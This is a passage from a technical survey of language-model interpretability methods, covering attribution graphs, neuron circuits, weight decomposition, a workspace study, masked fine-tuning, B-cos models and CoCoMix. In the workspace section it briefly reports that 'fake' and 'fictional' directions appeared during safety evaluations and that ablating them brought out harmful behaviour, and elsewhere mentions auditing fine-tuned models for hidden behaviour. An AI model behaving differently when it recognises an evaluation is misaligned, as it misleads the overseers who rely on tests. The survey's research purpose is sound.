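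The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku, of which an average of 88 and 235 were active per token. Their reconstruction errors were about 11.5 and 21.7 percent. When the team replaced all of the small model's feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. That test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher. There is no equivalent figure for Haiku, whose larger reconstruction error suggests that it is harder to approximate.

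### A separate model for each prompt

A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time can't explain the original's answers, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the leftover term at every block and token, and add these terms to the stand-in as constants. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. The resulting "local replacement model" produces exactly the same logits as the original. This match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the leftover terms make up any difference, however bad the features are.

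The freezing makes the arithmetic simple. Apart from each feature's own threshold, everything between two features is now multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The arrow from a feature s to a later feature t has the size

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t),

where a_s is the activity of s, and w adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The arrows into t add up to its total input before the threshold. With invented numbers for the Dallas prompt, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 from Texas, 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 from capital cities, and 0.4 from the leftover term of some earlier block. Its input is 4.2, and the graph predicts that switching off Texas will reduce this to 1.2. The 0.4 comes from what the team calls an error node, which has arrows going out and none coming in.

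Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune them, the team takes the absolute size of each arrow and scales the arrows into each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix A. Its entries give the influence of one node on another in a single step, the entries of A² give influence in two steps, and

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives influence by every route. The program then keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes. People still have to read the features, label them, and group the similar ones by hand, because none of the automatic groupings the team tried was good enough.

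### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. In one of the graph's parallel paths, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum by combining a number in the thirties with a number near 59 to get about 92. Together, these results leave 95 as the best candidate. Almost no features represent the full solution until the last few layers.

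The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" looks like an unnecessary detour, and a short argument shows why the model needs something like it. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number, plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Write f(x, y) for that input. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because each side contains the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect a sum in one step from separate features for the two numbers. Something has to look up particular combinations first.

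Addition also allowed an unusually strict check of the labels, since the researchers could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. Before this check, they had made many labeling mistakes, such as labeling the "6 plus 9" feature "sum ends in 5" because of what tended to follow it in ordinary text. Labels in other subjects are probably worse, because nobody can list every case in which a feature for, say, refusing a request should be active.

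To test the graph, the team reversed the sign of chosen features' activities in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The experiment supports the existence of two separate paths much better than it supports any account of what happens inside them. Adding the surviving 9 to itself would explain the 98, but the same explanation predicts 92, from 6 + 6, when "ends in 9" is reversed, and the model answered 91.

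### How much the graphs explain

The graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, an online wiki that summarises Anthropic's papers. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, and the published examples come from the successes.

Successful graphs are also incomplete. On one prompt used to compare methods, 80 percent of the input to the nodes that mattered came from features and tokens instead of error nodes. Only 61 percent of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt, because tracing stops at any error node. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 78 percent on the first measure and 37 percent on the second.

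The graph's arrows partly predict effects in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. When the researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the effects became less similar, especially in size. In the case studies, the researchers usually disturbed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which is an easier test to pass than naming the layer and the size in advance.

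The largest omission from attribution graphs is an explanation of attention. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention weights as given. Researchers have known for years that small models do this with attention heads that attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Ameisen and colleagues concede that leaving this out might even count as a regression.

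Attribution graphs leave out even more when the key step happens in attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph shows that the model answered B because of a feature that was active on the tokens after "(B)", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that respond to correct answers and play a crucial part, but they could only conjecture how attention connects these features to the letter. They also held the attention weights fixed in the interventions used to test the graph, so a graph can pass all of these tests without the key step being examined.

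Other gaps come from the features. The model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from. A safety investigator would most like to understand how a model handles unusual text like this. The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it invented a fact requires explaining why these features were off. The team did this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, but they had to suspect the mechanism beforehand. Features can also be too narrow: in a set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active in all twelve.

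Each graph also covers a single prompt. The transcoder's weights between features are the same for every prompt, but because millions of features share the same hidden state, many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Most of these general connections made sense within the small set of features used for addition, but elsewhere they were mostly hard to interpret.

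Building an attribution graph leaves the original model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the model's capability. It does require training a transcoder and hours of human work on each graph. Researchers can now share the work of training. Anthropic released the tools for open-weight models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have described replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

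### Could a different graph fit equally well?

Maxime Méloux of Université Grenoble Alpes and co-workers argue that a graph that passes its tests may be only one of many that would pass. In networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and single circuits that fitted more than one algorithm. Statisticians call such an explanation non-identifiable, meaning that collecting more of the same evidence can't single it out.

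*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) extends the complaint to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to their emotions. This happened because the standard software made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper cites similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

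Interventions deal with one version of the objection fairly well. Suppose two parts of a model each add 3 to the logit of "Austin", which would otherwise trail its nearest rival by 2. If we keep either part and ablate everything else, Austin still wins, so two different circuits each reproduce the answer. But Austin also wins if we ablate only the first part, which shows that the first part is not the whole circuit. Only the circuit containing both parts passes both tests, because Austin loses only when we ablate both. An analyst who runs only the first test could mistake either part for the whole circuit.

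Interventions are much less useful for choosing between rival accounts that divide up the same vector differently. In the invented SAE example, the hidden state (1.3, 1.5) was either 1.3 units of French plus 1.5 of legal text, or 1.98 units of "French court ruling" plus a small leftover. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 2 and adds the results, for a total of 4.3. On the first account, French contributes 1.3, and removing it lowers the total by 1.3. On the second, each unit of the court-ruling feature adds 2.2, so the feature contributes 1.98 × 2.2 = 4.36, and removing it lowers the total by 4.36. Both predictions are correct because both accounts are arithmetic on the same two numbers. The intervention shows that each direction has the predicted effect, but not which one the model uses as a unit.

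In a real model, later nonlinear steps could break such a tie if researchers worked out where the two accounts disagree and tested them there. Méloux and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, in which researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and compare it with explicit alternatives. The addition study compares only one graph with the model. Its interventions are convincing evidence that Haiku handles the last digit and the rough size separately, and that conclusion would hold under most ways of redrawing the features. The individual features are less certain, especially since SAEs trained from different random seeds find partly different ones.

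### Circuits made of neurons

Analysts can avoid units that depend on a training run by using the model's neurons, which are the same for every analyst. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML, 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit made of neurons need not be enormous. The usual objection to neurons is that it would be, because each neuron does too many things.

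They used a standard test of grammar on Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Let m be the difference between the two logits. The researchers score each neuron by

(its activity on the original sentence − its activity on the altered one) × (how fast m changes with its activity),

and take the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They then hold all the others at their average values and see how much of m survives. A faithful circuit keeps nearly all of it. A complete one also leaves nearly nothing behind when the researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest.

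About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to score nearly perfectly on both measures. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. Many of those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from that output were about a hundred times larger. They also estimated the rate of change with a noisier method. With both problems corrected, neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as SAE circuits, even though the SAE circuits could include error terms. Neurons have no error terms because they are part of the model's original computation.

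Arora and colleagues then tested questions like the Dallas one on the instruction-tuned version of the model. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. For this purpose, at least, they did not need to train 30 million features first. Like Anthropic's method, theirs freezes attention while scoring the neurons, although the final tests run on the unmodified model. Most of the measurements concern one simple grammar rule in sentences built from templates. Someone also still has to work out what a circuit's 200 neurons do before the circuit is readable.

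### Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons can be read. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project whose automatic explanations fitted fewer than 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons, and had long accepted superposition as the reason, a view the essay retracts. Neurons in recent models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the essay counts each sign separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, it estimates that about 90 percent of these positive and negative sides have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

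The essay argues that a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions mostly grew out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron finds two unrelated triggers. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated extra functions until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". A tool that looked only at the preceding text had not shown this. The essay also revisits the image model on which much of the case for superposition rested. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

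If this is right, SAEs, transcoders and some of the models redesigned to avoid superposition solve a much smaller problem than their inventors thought. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, though, and the percentages depend on judgements about what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be before it stops counting.

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only a few of its many feed-forward "experts" for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent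 accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Some neurons were polysemantic.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, forum writer testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations,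 so it matters a great deal which prompts the neurons look clean on.

The most useful reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within Goodfire's limit of 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token. Both sides can be right. Each neuron may have a short description even if many thousands of neurons contribute to one token, and someone still has to find the few that explain the answer.

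*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, interprets neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts that activate it are unrelated, but its effect is the same in both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1 percent of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented things related to the fact.

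*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features also fell short of those classifiers.

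### Splitting up the weights

Other researchers take apart the weight matrices of a trained model instead of its activations. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. If h is the vector that enters, then

hW ≈ hAB = z₁B₁ + z₂B₂ + … + z_m B_m,

where z_i is the dot product of h with column i of A, and B_i is row i of B. Each term is a unit that reads a few entries of h, computes one number, and writes it to a few entries of the output. Removing a unit deletes one term of the sum and leaves the others unchanged. A standard factorisation would also give a sum of this form, but each unit would read from and write to nearly everything.

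The fitting procedure caps the number of nonzero entries and alternates between improving A and improving B, holding the other fixed. It minimises the error on vectors the model actually encounters, so it doesn't use entries on directions that never come up. At equal fidelity to the original model, the procedure needed less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders needed, and the resulting circuits typically had fewer connections. The researchers replaced single matrices in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. In GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices together, after some fine-tuning of the nonzero entries to stop errors from accumulating.

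The approach covers attention matrices, which transcoders do not, and needs no second network. It also gives an existing model some of the sparse connections that other researchers build in during training. However, the connection counts come from small, predefined tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun, and a unit with few connections can still lack a simple meaning.

### Anthropic's workspace paper

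The last of these methods has its labels built in. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reads hidden states as lists of words. Nudge a hidden state in a middle layer slightly, and the final hidden states for that token and the later ones will shift. The Jacobian is the table of how much each number at the end moves for each number nudged. The researchers average this table over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer ℓ. For a new hidden state h, they compute

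softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the model's own final matrix, which turns a hidden state into logits. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly h tends to make the model produce it, now or later. Averaging removes what is peculiar to any one prompt.

The top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". In other tests, words for a bug appeared as the model read faulty code. Words like "fake" and "fictional" appeared during some safety evaluations, and ablating their directions sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

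The paper compares these directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary, adds that Claude, when asked, can report what these directions represent better than it can report other parts of its hidden states. The causal evidence is good. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and ablating the directions this training had put in place largely undid the improvement.

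This method needs no learned dictionary or labelling, but it names only concepts that fit in a single token (the paper describes extensions for longer phrases), and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It also gives no arrows, so it can show that "fake" is present but not what put it there. When the researchers suppress these directions, the model gets worse at complicated reasoning but still writes fluently and makes many inferences. This may be the most awkward finding for people who design interpretable models. Ordinary training seems to produce a small set of nameable concepts by itself, but also a great deal of computation that doesn't need them. A model that has to pass everything through named concepts must either find names for that computation too or let it through unnamed.

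## Fine-tuning on masked text so that word-importance scores can be checked

Input attribution scores each word in the input for its effect on the output. It explains less than an attribution graph because it treats everything between the words and the answer as one step, but it works on almost any model and anyone can read the result. It is hard to know whether the scores are right. Researchers have made them easier to check by changing fine-tuning in two ways. One teaches the model to handle missing words, and the other changes the arithmetic so that the scores add up to the output.

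### Two ways to score a word

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if we changed a word's vector slightly. Let f(x) be the output, such as the score for "positive review", and x_i the vector for word i. The gradient of f with respect to x_i lists how fast f changes with each number in that vector. We can score the word by the gradient's overall size, or by multiplying the gradient by x_i, a method called "input times gradient".

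A small nudge can be a poor guide to a word's total effect. Suppose the output rises in step with a single input number until that number reaches 1, then stays flat at 1. If the number is 2, the gradient is zero, although without this input the output would be 0 instead of 1. Integrated gradients, a popular remedy, averages the gradient at k points on the way from a blank baseline b to the actual input:

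score_i = (x_i − b_i) · average of the gradient at b + (j/k)(x − b), for j = 1 to k.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. With enough points, the scores for all the words add up to f(x) − f(b).

Removal methods delete a word, or replace it with a special mask token, and run the model again. The simplest is leave-one-out:

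score_i = f(x) − f(x with word i masked).

LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, also perturb the input and record how the output changes, as Gao and colleagues describe. Any of these scores can include a sign, which shows whether a word raises or lowers the output, or give only the size of the change.

### What a gap does to an ordinary model

Suppose a review classifier gives "The ending was wonderful" a 94 percent chance of being positive. Masking "wonderful" lowers this to 54 percent, and masking "was" lowers it to 64 percent, so their leave-one-out scores are 0.40 and 0.30. Much of both drops is probably the model's response to the gap itself, because "was" is unlikely to matter three quarters as much as "wonderful". This problem is common in deletion tests.

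Masked text can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, even for models such as RoBERTa that learned language by filling in blanks. Developers usually mask only 12 to 15 percent of the words during pretraining, while a thorough removal test masks up to all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning then uses complete sentences, so the model may forget how to handle the mask token.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) showed the effect in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by masking every word, which left the classifier with only the length of the text. A sensible model would still do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

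An earlier solution was to mask the supposedly important words throughout the dataset and train a new model on the result. If the new model does badly, the words mattered. But this requires many training runs and measures a different model from the one people use. The positions of the masked words can also reveal the correct answer, because the attribution method used that answer to select the words.

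### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues instead fine-tune the model on both masked and unmasked text. They leave half of each training batch untouched. For every example in the other half, they draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 100 percent and mask roughly that share of the words. The model has to give the correct label either way. They treat the validation data similarly, so the decision about when to stop training also depends on performance on masked text.

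The team tested this on RoBERTa models with 125 million and 355 million parameters, using 16 classification datasets. These covered sentiment, paraphrases, logical inference, grammatical acceptability, question answering, and diagnoses of anaemia and diabetes in medical records. Accuracy on complete text did not fall on average, and it rose slightly on some tasks. When the researchers masked every example in a batch instead of half of them, accuracy fell and training often failed to converge. Masking half took roughly twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning, and the larger model sometimes failed to converge on two artificial question-answering tasks.

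With every word masked, the models now did about as well as guessing the most common answer. The team also ran a statistical test that compares a model's hidden states on masked test examples with those on masked validation examples. After masked fine-tuning, it no longer found a difference, except on a few datasets at 100 percent masking. This doesn't prove that the inputs are normal for the model, since the test may have missed a difference, but earlier removal studies had not checked at all.

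### The erasure test, on one sentence and on two datasets

Once fine-tuning has made masked text a normal input for the model, we can test any attribution method by masking the words it ranks highest. We mask the top 10 percent, recompute the scores on the remaining words, mask the next 10 percent, and continue until no words remain. Recomputing matters because, in a review that contains both "great" and "excellent", each word can hide the other's importance. If the ranking is faithful, the model's performance should fall faster than it does when words are masked in random order.

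In the earlier example, "The ending was wonderful", suppose a model fine-tuned on masked text outputs 0.94 whenever "wonderful" is visible and 0.50 otherwise. One attribution method ranks "wonderful" first, and another ranks it last.

| Words masked | Random order, on average | "wonderful" first | "wonderful" last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
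| 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method that ranks "wonderful" first is below the random order by 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11, a total of 0.66. This is the highest possible total in this example, so the method scores 100 percent. A method that ranks "was" first and "wonderful" second totals 0.22, or 33 percent, and the one that ranks "wonderful" last scores −100 percent. The real test makes the same calculation using a model's performance on a whole test set.

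Scores above 100 percent are possible because the scale assumes that a blank input is the worst case. In "Dull start, wonderful ending", a method that tracks the sign of each word's importance masks "wonderful" early and leaves "dull" until the end. The remaining text then contains only evidence for the wrong answer, so the model performs worse than it does on a blank input.

For the smaller RoBERTa, Madsen and colleagues report these scores, in percent, on sentences from film reviews (SST2) and on artificial short stories with questions (bAbI-2):

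| Attribution method | Film reviews | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 187 | 139 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171 | 136 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 106 | 136 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 55 | 96 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45 | 98 |
| Size of the gradient | 40 | 96 |
| Input times gradient, unsigned | 24 | 92 |
| Input times gradient, signed | −12 | 66 |

Beam search looks directly for the masking order that scores best on the test, keeping the ten most promising partial orders at each step. It needs a number of model runs that grows with the square of the text's length, so the team could not use it on long documents. Across the 16 datasets, the masking-based methods were consistently the most faithful.

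In that ranking, keeping the sign matters at least as much as the choice between masking and gradients. It triples leave-one-out's score on film reviews, where unsigned leave-one-out beats unsigned integrated gradients by only ten points. On the stories, unsigned leave-one-out loses narrowly. Masking methods also have an advantage because they use the same operation as the test, and beam search optimises the test score itself. Their high scores show that they find the words whose absence changes the output, which is one reasonable definition of importance. Signed input times gradient did worse than random on film reviews, although its formula looks sensible, and nobody could have discovered this by looking at the words it highlighted.

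Masked fine-tuning may also have made the explanations more faithful, but this is less certain. There is a good theoretical reason to expect it for leave-one-out, because the inputs it relies on are no longer unfamiliar to the model. But the team could not use the erasure test to compare models with and without masked fine-tuning, because the test isn't valid on models without it. The older retraining test gave lower scores, such as 33 instead of 45 percent for unsigned integrated gradients on film reviews, but it has the flaws the new method was meant to avoid. Developers also have to decide on masked fine-tuning in advance. If a model is already in use without it, they can only check the explanations of a fine-tuned replacement.

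### B-cos models and an exact sum

B-cos language models build attribution into the computation. The idea comes from computer vision, and *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to pretrained language models.

It starts from a fact about ordinary networks. For any one input, a ReLU multiplies the number it receives by either 1 or 0, and attention multiplies vectors by weights that are fixed once we know the input. So for that input we can collapse the whole network into

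f(x) = W(x)x + b(x),

where W(x) is a matrix that depends on the input, and b(x) collects the constants, or bias terms, that the layers add along the way. W(x)x splits neatly into one contribution per word. But b(x) belongs to no word, and in practice W(x) gives large weights to irrelevant words.

B-cos models deal with b(x) by having no bias terms. To make W(x) cleaner, they replace the usual product of weights and input, w · x, with

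B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine similarity of the input and the weights. If x = (3, 4), weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in exactly the same direction, so the output is 5 whatever B is. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with x. They would normally give 3, but with B = 2 they give 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input, which pushes training towards weights that match useful patterns in the text.

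The conversion takes a pretrained model, deletes all its bias terms, removes the nonlinear function from the part that makes the final prediction, and replaces the other weight multiplications with B-cos versions that start from the same weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task then recovers the performance lost in these changes. The researchers chose a loss that scores each class separately because it rewards large outputs for the correct class, which increases the pressure on the weights to align with their inputs. They set B to 1.25 or 1.5. On one dataset, the converted model reached its best validation performance in 4,330 steps, compared with 6,670 for ordinary fine-tuning. Producing an explanation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 to 67 seconds for the post-hoc methods they timed.

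The contributions add up exactly to the output, but deleting a word doesn't necessarily lower the output by exactly that word's contribution. Suppose the two numbers in x = (3, 4) stand for two words, with weights of (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2. The words contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output of 5. If we delete the second word, x becomes (3, 0), its cosine with the weights drops to 0.6, and the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The output falls by 3.92 instead of 3.2 because W(x) changes along with x. Attribution graphs have the same weakness when they freeze attention, since they are exact for the given input but only approximate what would happen with another.

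### Results for B-cos classifiers

For BERT, another model trained by filling in blanks, the conversion lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point in sorting news stories by topic and by 3 points on IMDB film reviews. Accuracy in detecting hate speech fell from 80.8 to 78.6 percent. Wang and colleagues found that extra pretraining after the conversion could reduce the drop on IMDB to about 1 point, but this took more than eight times as many steps.

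They tested the explanations with a deletion test and a pointing game. The deletion test measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-ranked words are removed. The pointing game joins two texts from different classes and measures how much of the positive score for each class is assigned to the text from that class. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Dataset | Deletion: best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | Deletion: B-cos BERT | Pointing: best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | Pointing: B-cos BERT |
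|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 52.2 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | 58.3 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

The strong deletion results are ambiguous because neither model had learned to handle gaps in the task. A larger fall in confidence could mean a better explanation or a model that copes worse with missing words. Masked fine-tuning was designed to solve this problem, and applying it to a B-cos model would help distinguish the two. The pointing game is the fairer comparison because it deletes nothing. On that test, B-cos leads clearly on hate speech and slightly on news, but has no lead on film reviews. With RoBERTa, one post-hoc method beat it on news by 90.4 to 86.6.

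Five people also rated explanations for 100 short texts. They found B-cos explanations easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than those from three post-hoc methods. These ratings are useful, but they measure how convincing the explanations are as well as how clear.

Aligned weights can make a model rely more heavily on crude cues. In the hate-speech data, 49 percent of the test posts containing the word "black" were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT classified 53 percent of them as toxic, compared with 57 percent for the B-cos version with B = 1.5 and 74 percent for the one with B = 2.5. The explanations make this reliance easier to notice, but a developer who raises B to shorten them may end up with a more biased model and explanations that do worse in the deletion test.

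### From classifiers to text generators

A generative model predicts one token at a time, so each token it writes needs its own set of importance scores. Wang and colleagues converted GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B using a low B of 1.1 and further training on 500,000 and 4 million sentences, respectively. They then tested explanations of why a model prefers one continuation to another, such as "herself" to "himself" after "Katherine can't help", where the ideal explanation ranks "Katherine" first. On nine grammar tests of this kind, the B-cos explanations for Llama scored 0.70 on average, where 1 means that the right word always came first. Masking one word at a time scored 0.62 and random ranking 0.51. On sentences where the model has to work out who received an object, B-cos scored 0.99 and masking 0.48. These tests check whether the highlighted words are the ones a linguist would choose,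 which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than an intervention.

Conversion may have worsened Llama's predictions more than it appears. The paper gives Llama's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, as 2.51 before conversion and 2.64 after. Figures this low look like next-token losses, which are the logarithm of perplexity. If they are, Llama's perplexity rose by about 14 percent. GPT-2's figure improved slightly, from 3.10 to 3.04.

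Madsen and colleagues left models that generate text to future work, but suggested masking random input tokens while training the model to continue the text as usual. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) get a similar benefit with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter text generator trained from the start to restore masked tokens.

The main limit of word scores remains after scaling up. B-cos models give the phrase "not good" a sensible total, but they score "good" itself as positive in some sentences and negative in others, because a single number per word can't show that one word reverses another. Wang and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to questions that require several steps or outside knowledge. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a perfectly faithful attribution could highlight "capital"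 and "Dallas" whether or not the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because "Texas" is not in the question and so gets no score.

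## CoCoMix: pretraining a model to predict extracted concepts

An intermediate step such as Texas can appear in an explanation only if the model has a named place to represent it. Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix) creates such places during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) started from features that a sparse autoencoder had found in an older model, GPT-2. They trained new models to predict these features alongside the next token, and fed the predictions back into the new models' hidden states. The team, largely at Meta, mainly wanted to improve training. Many tokens are words like "the", and they hoped that a more meaningful target would teach a model faster.

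### Following one token

The extractor consists of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a top-k SAE with 32,768 features, trained on GPT-2's sixth layer. Both stay frozen. For each token of the training text, the SAE's encoder gives every feature an activity. The most active features aren't always the ones that matter for the next token, so the researchers score each feature by

its activity × (how fast GPT-2's log-probability for the true next token rises with that activity).

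They use the activity before the top-k step, so even a feature that this step would switch off can score highly. The four features with the highest scores become the labels for that token. (The published formula uses the gradient of the loss, which taken literally would favour features that make the right token less likely. This is presumably a slip, since the paper describes the selected concepts as useful.)

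Suppose the text is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin", and we have reached "is". With invented numbers, and two labels instead of four:

| Feature | Activity | Effect on log-probability of "Austin" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Capital cities | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Forms of "to be" | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Choosing by activity alone would put the verb first. The score picks Texas and capital cities.

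The new model reads the same text. At an early layer, a matrix M turns its hidden state h into one logit per concept, z = Mh. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the concept loss is the average negative log probability of the labels. If the model gives the labels Texas and capital cities probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the concept loss is (0.69 + 1.61) / 2 = 1.15.

The model then keeps the 32 largest logits, sets the others to zero, and compresses the result into a vector the size of a hidden state:

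ĉ = W TopK(z) + b.

This vector goes into the sequence right after h, as if it were an extra token, so the remaining layers receive h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. If they end up giving "Austin" a probability of 0.25, the next-token loss is 1.39. The combined loss for the token is

next-token loss + λ × concept loss,

with λ = 0.1, which comes to 1.39 + 0.115, or about 1.50. After training, developers can discard GPT-2 and the SAE, because the new model predicts the concepts from its own hidden states.

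### Fewer tokens, but more computation per token

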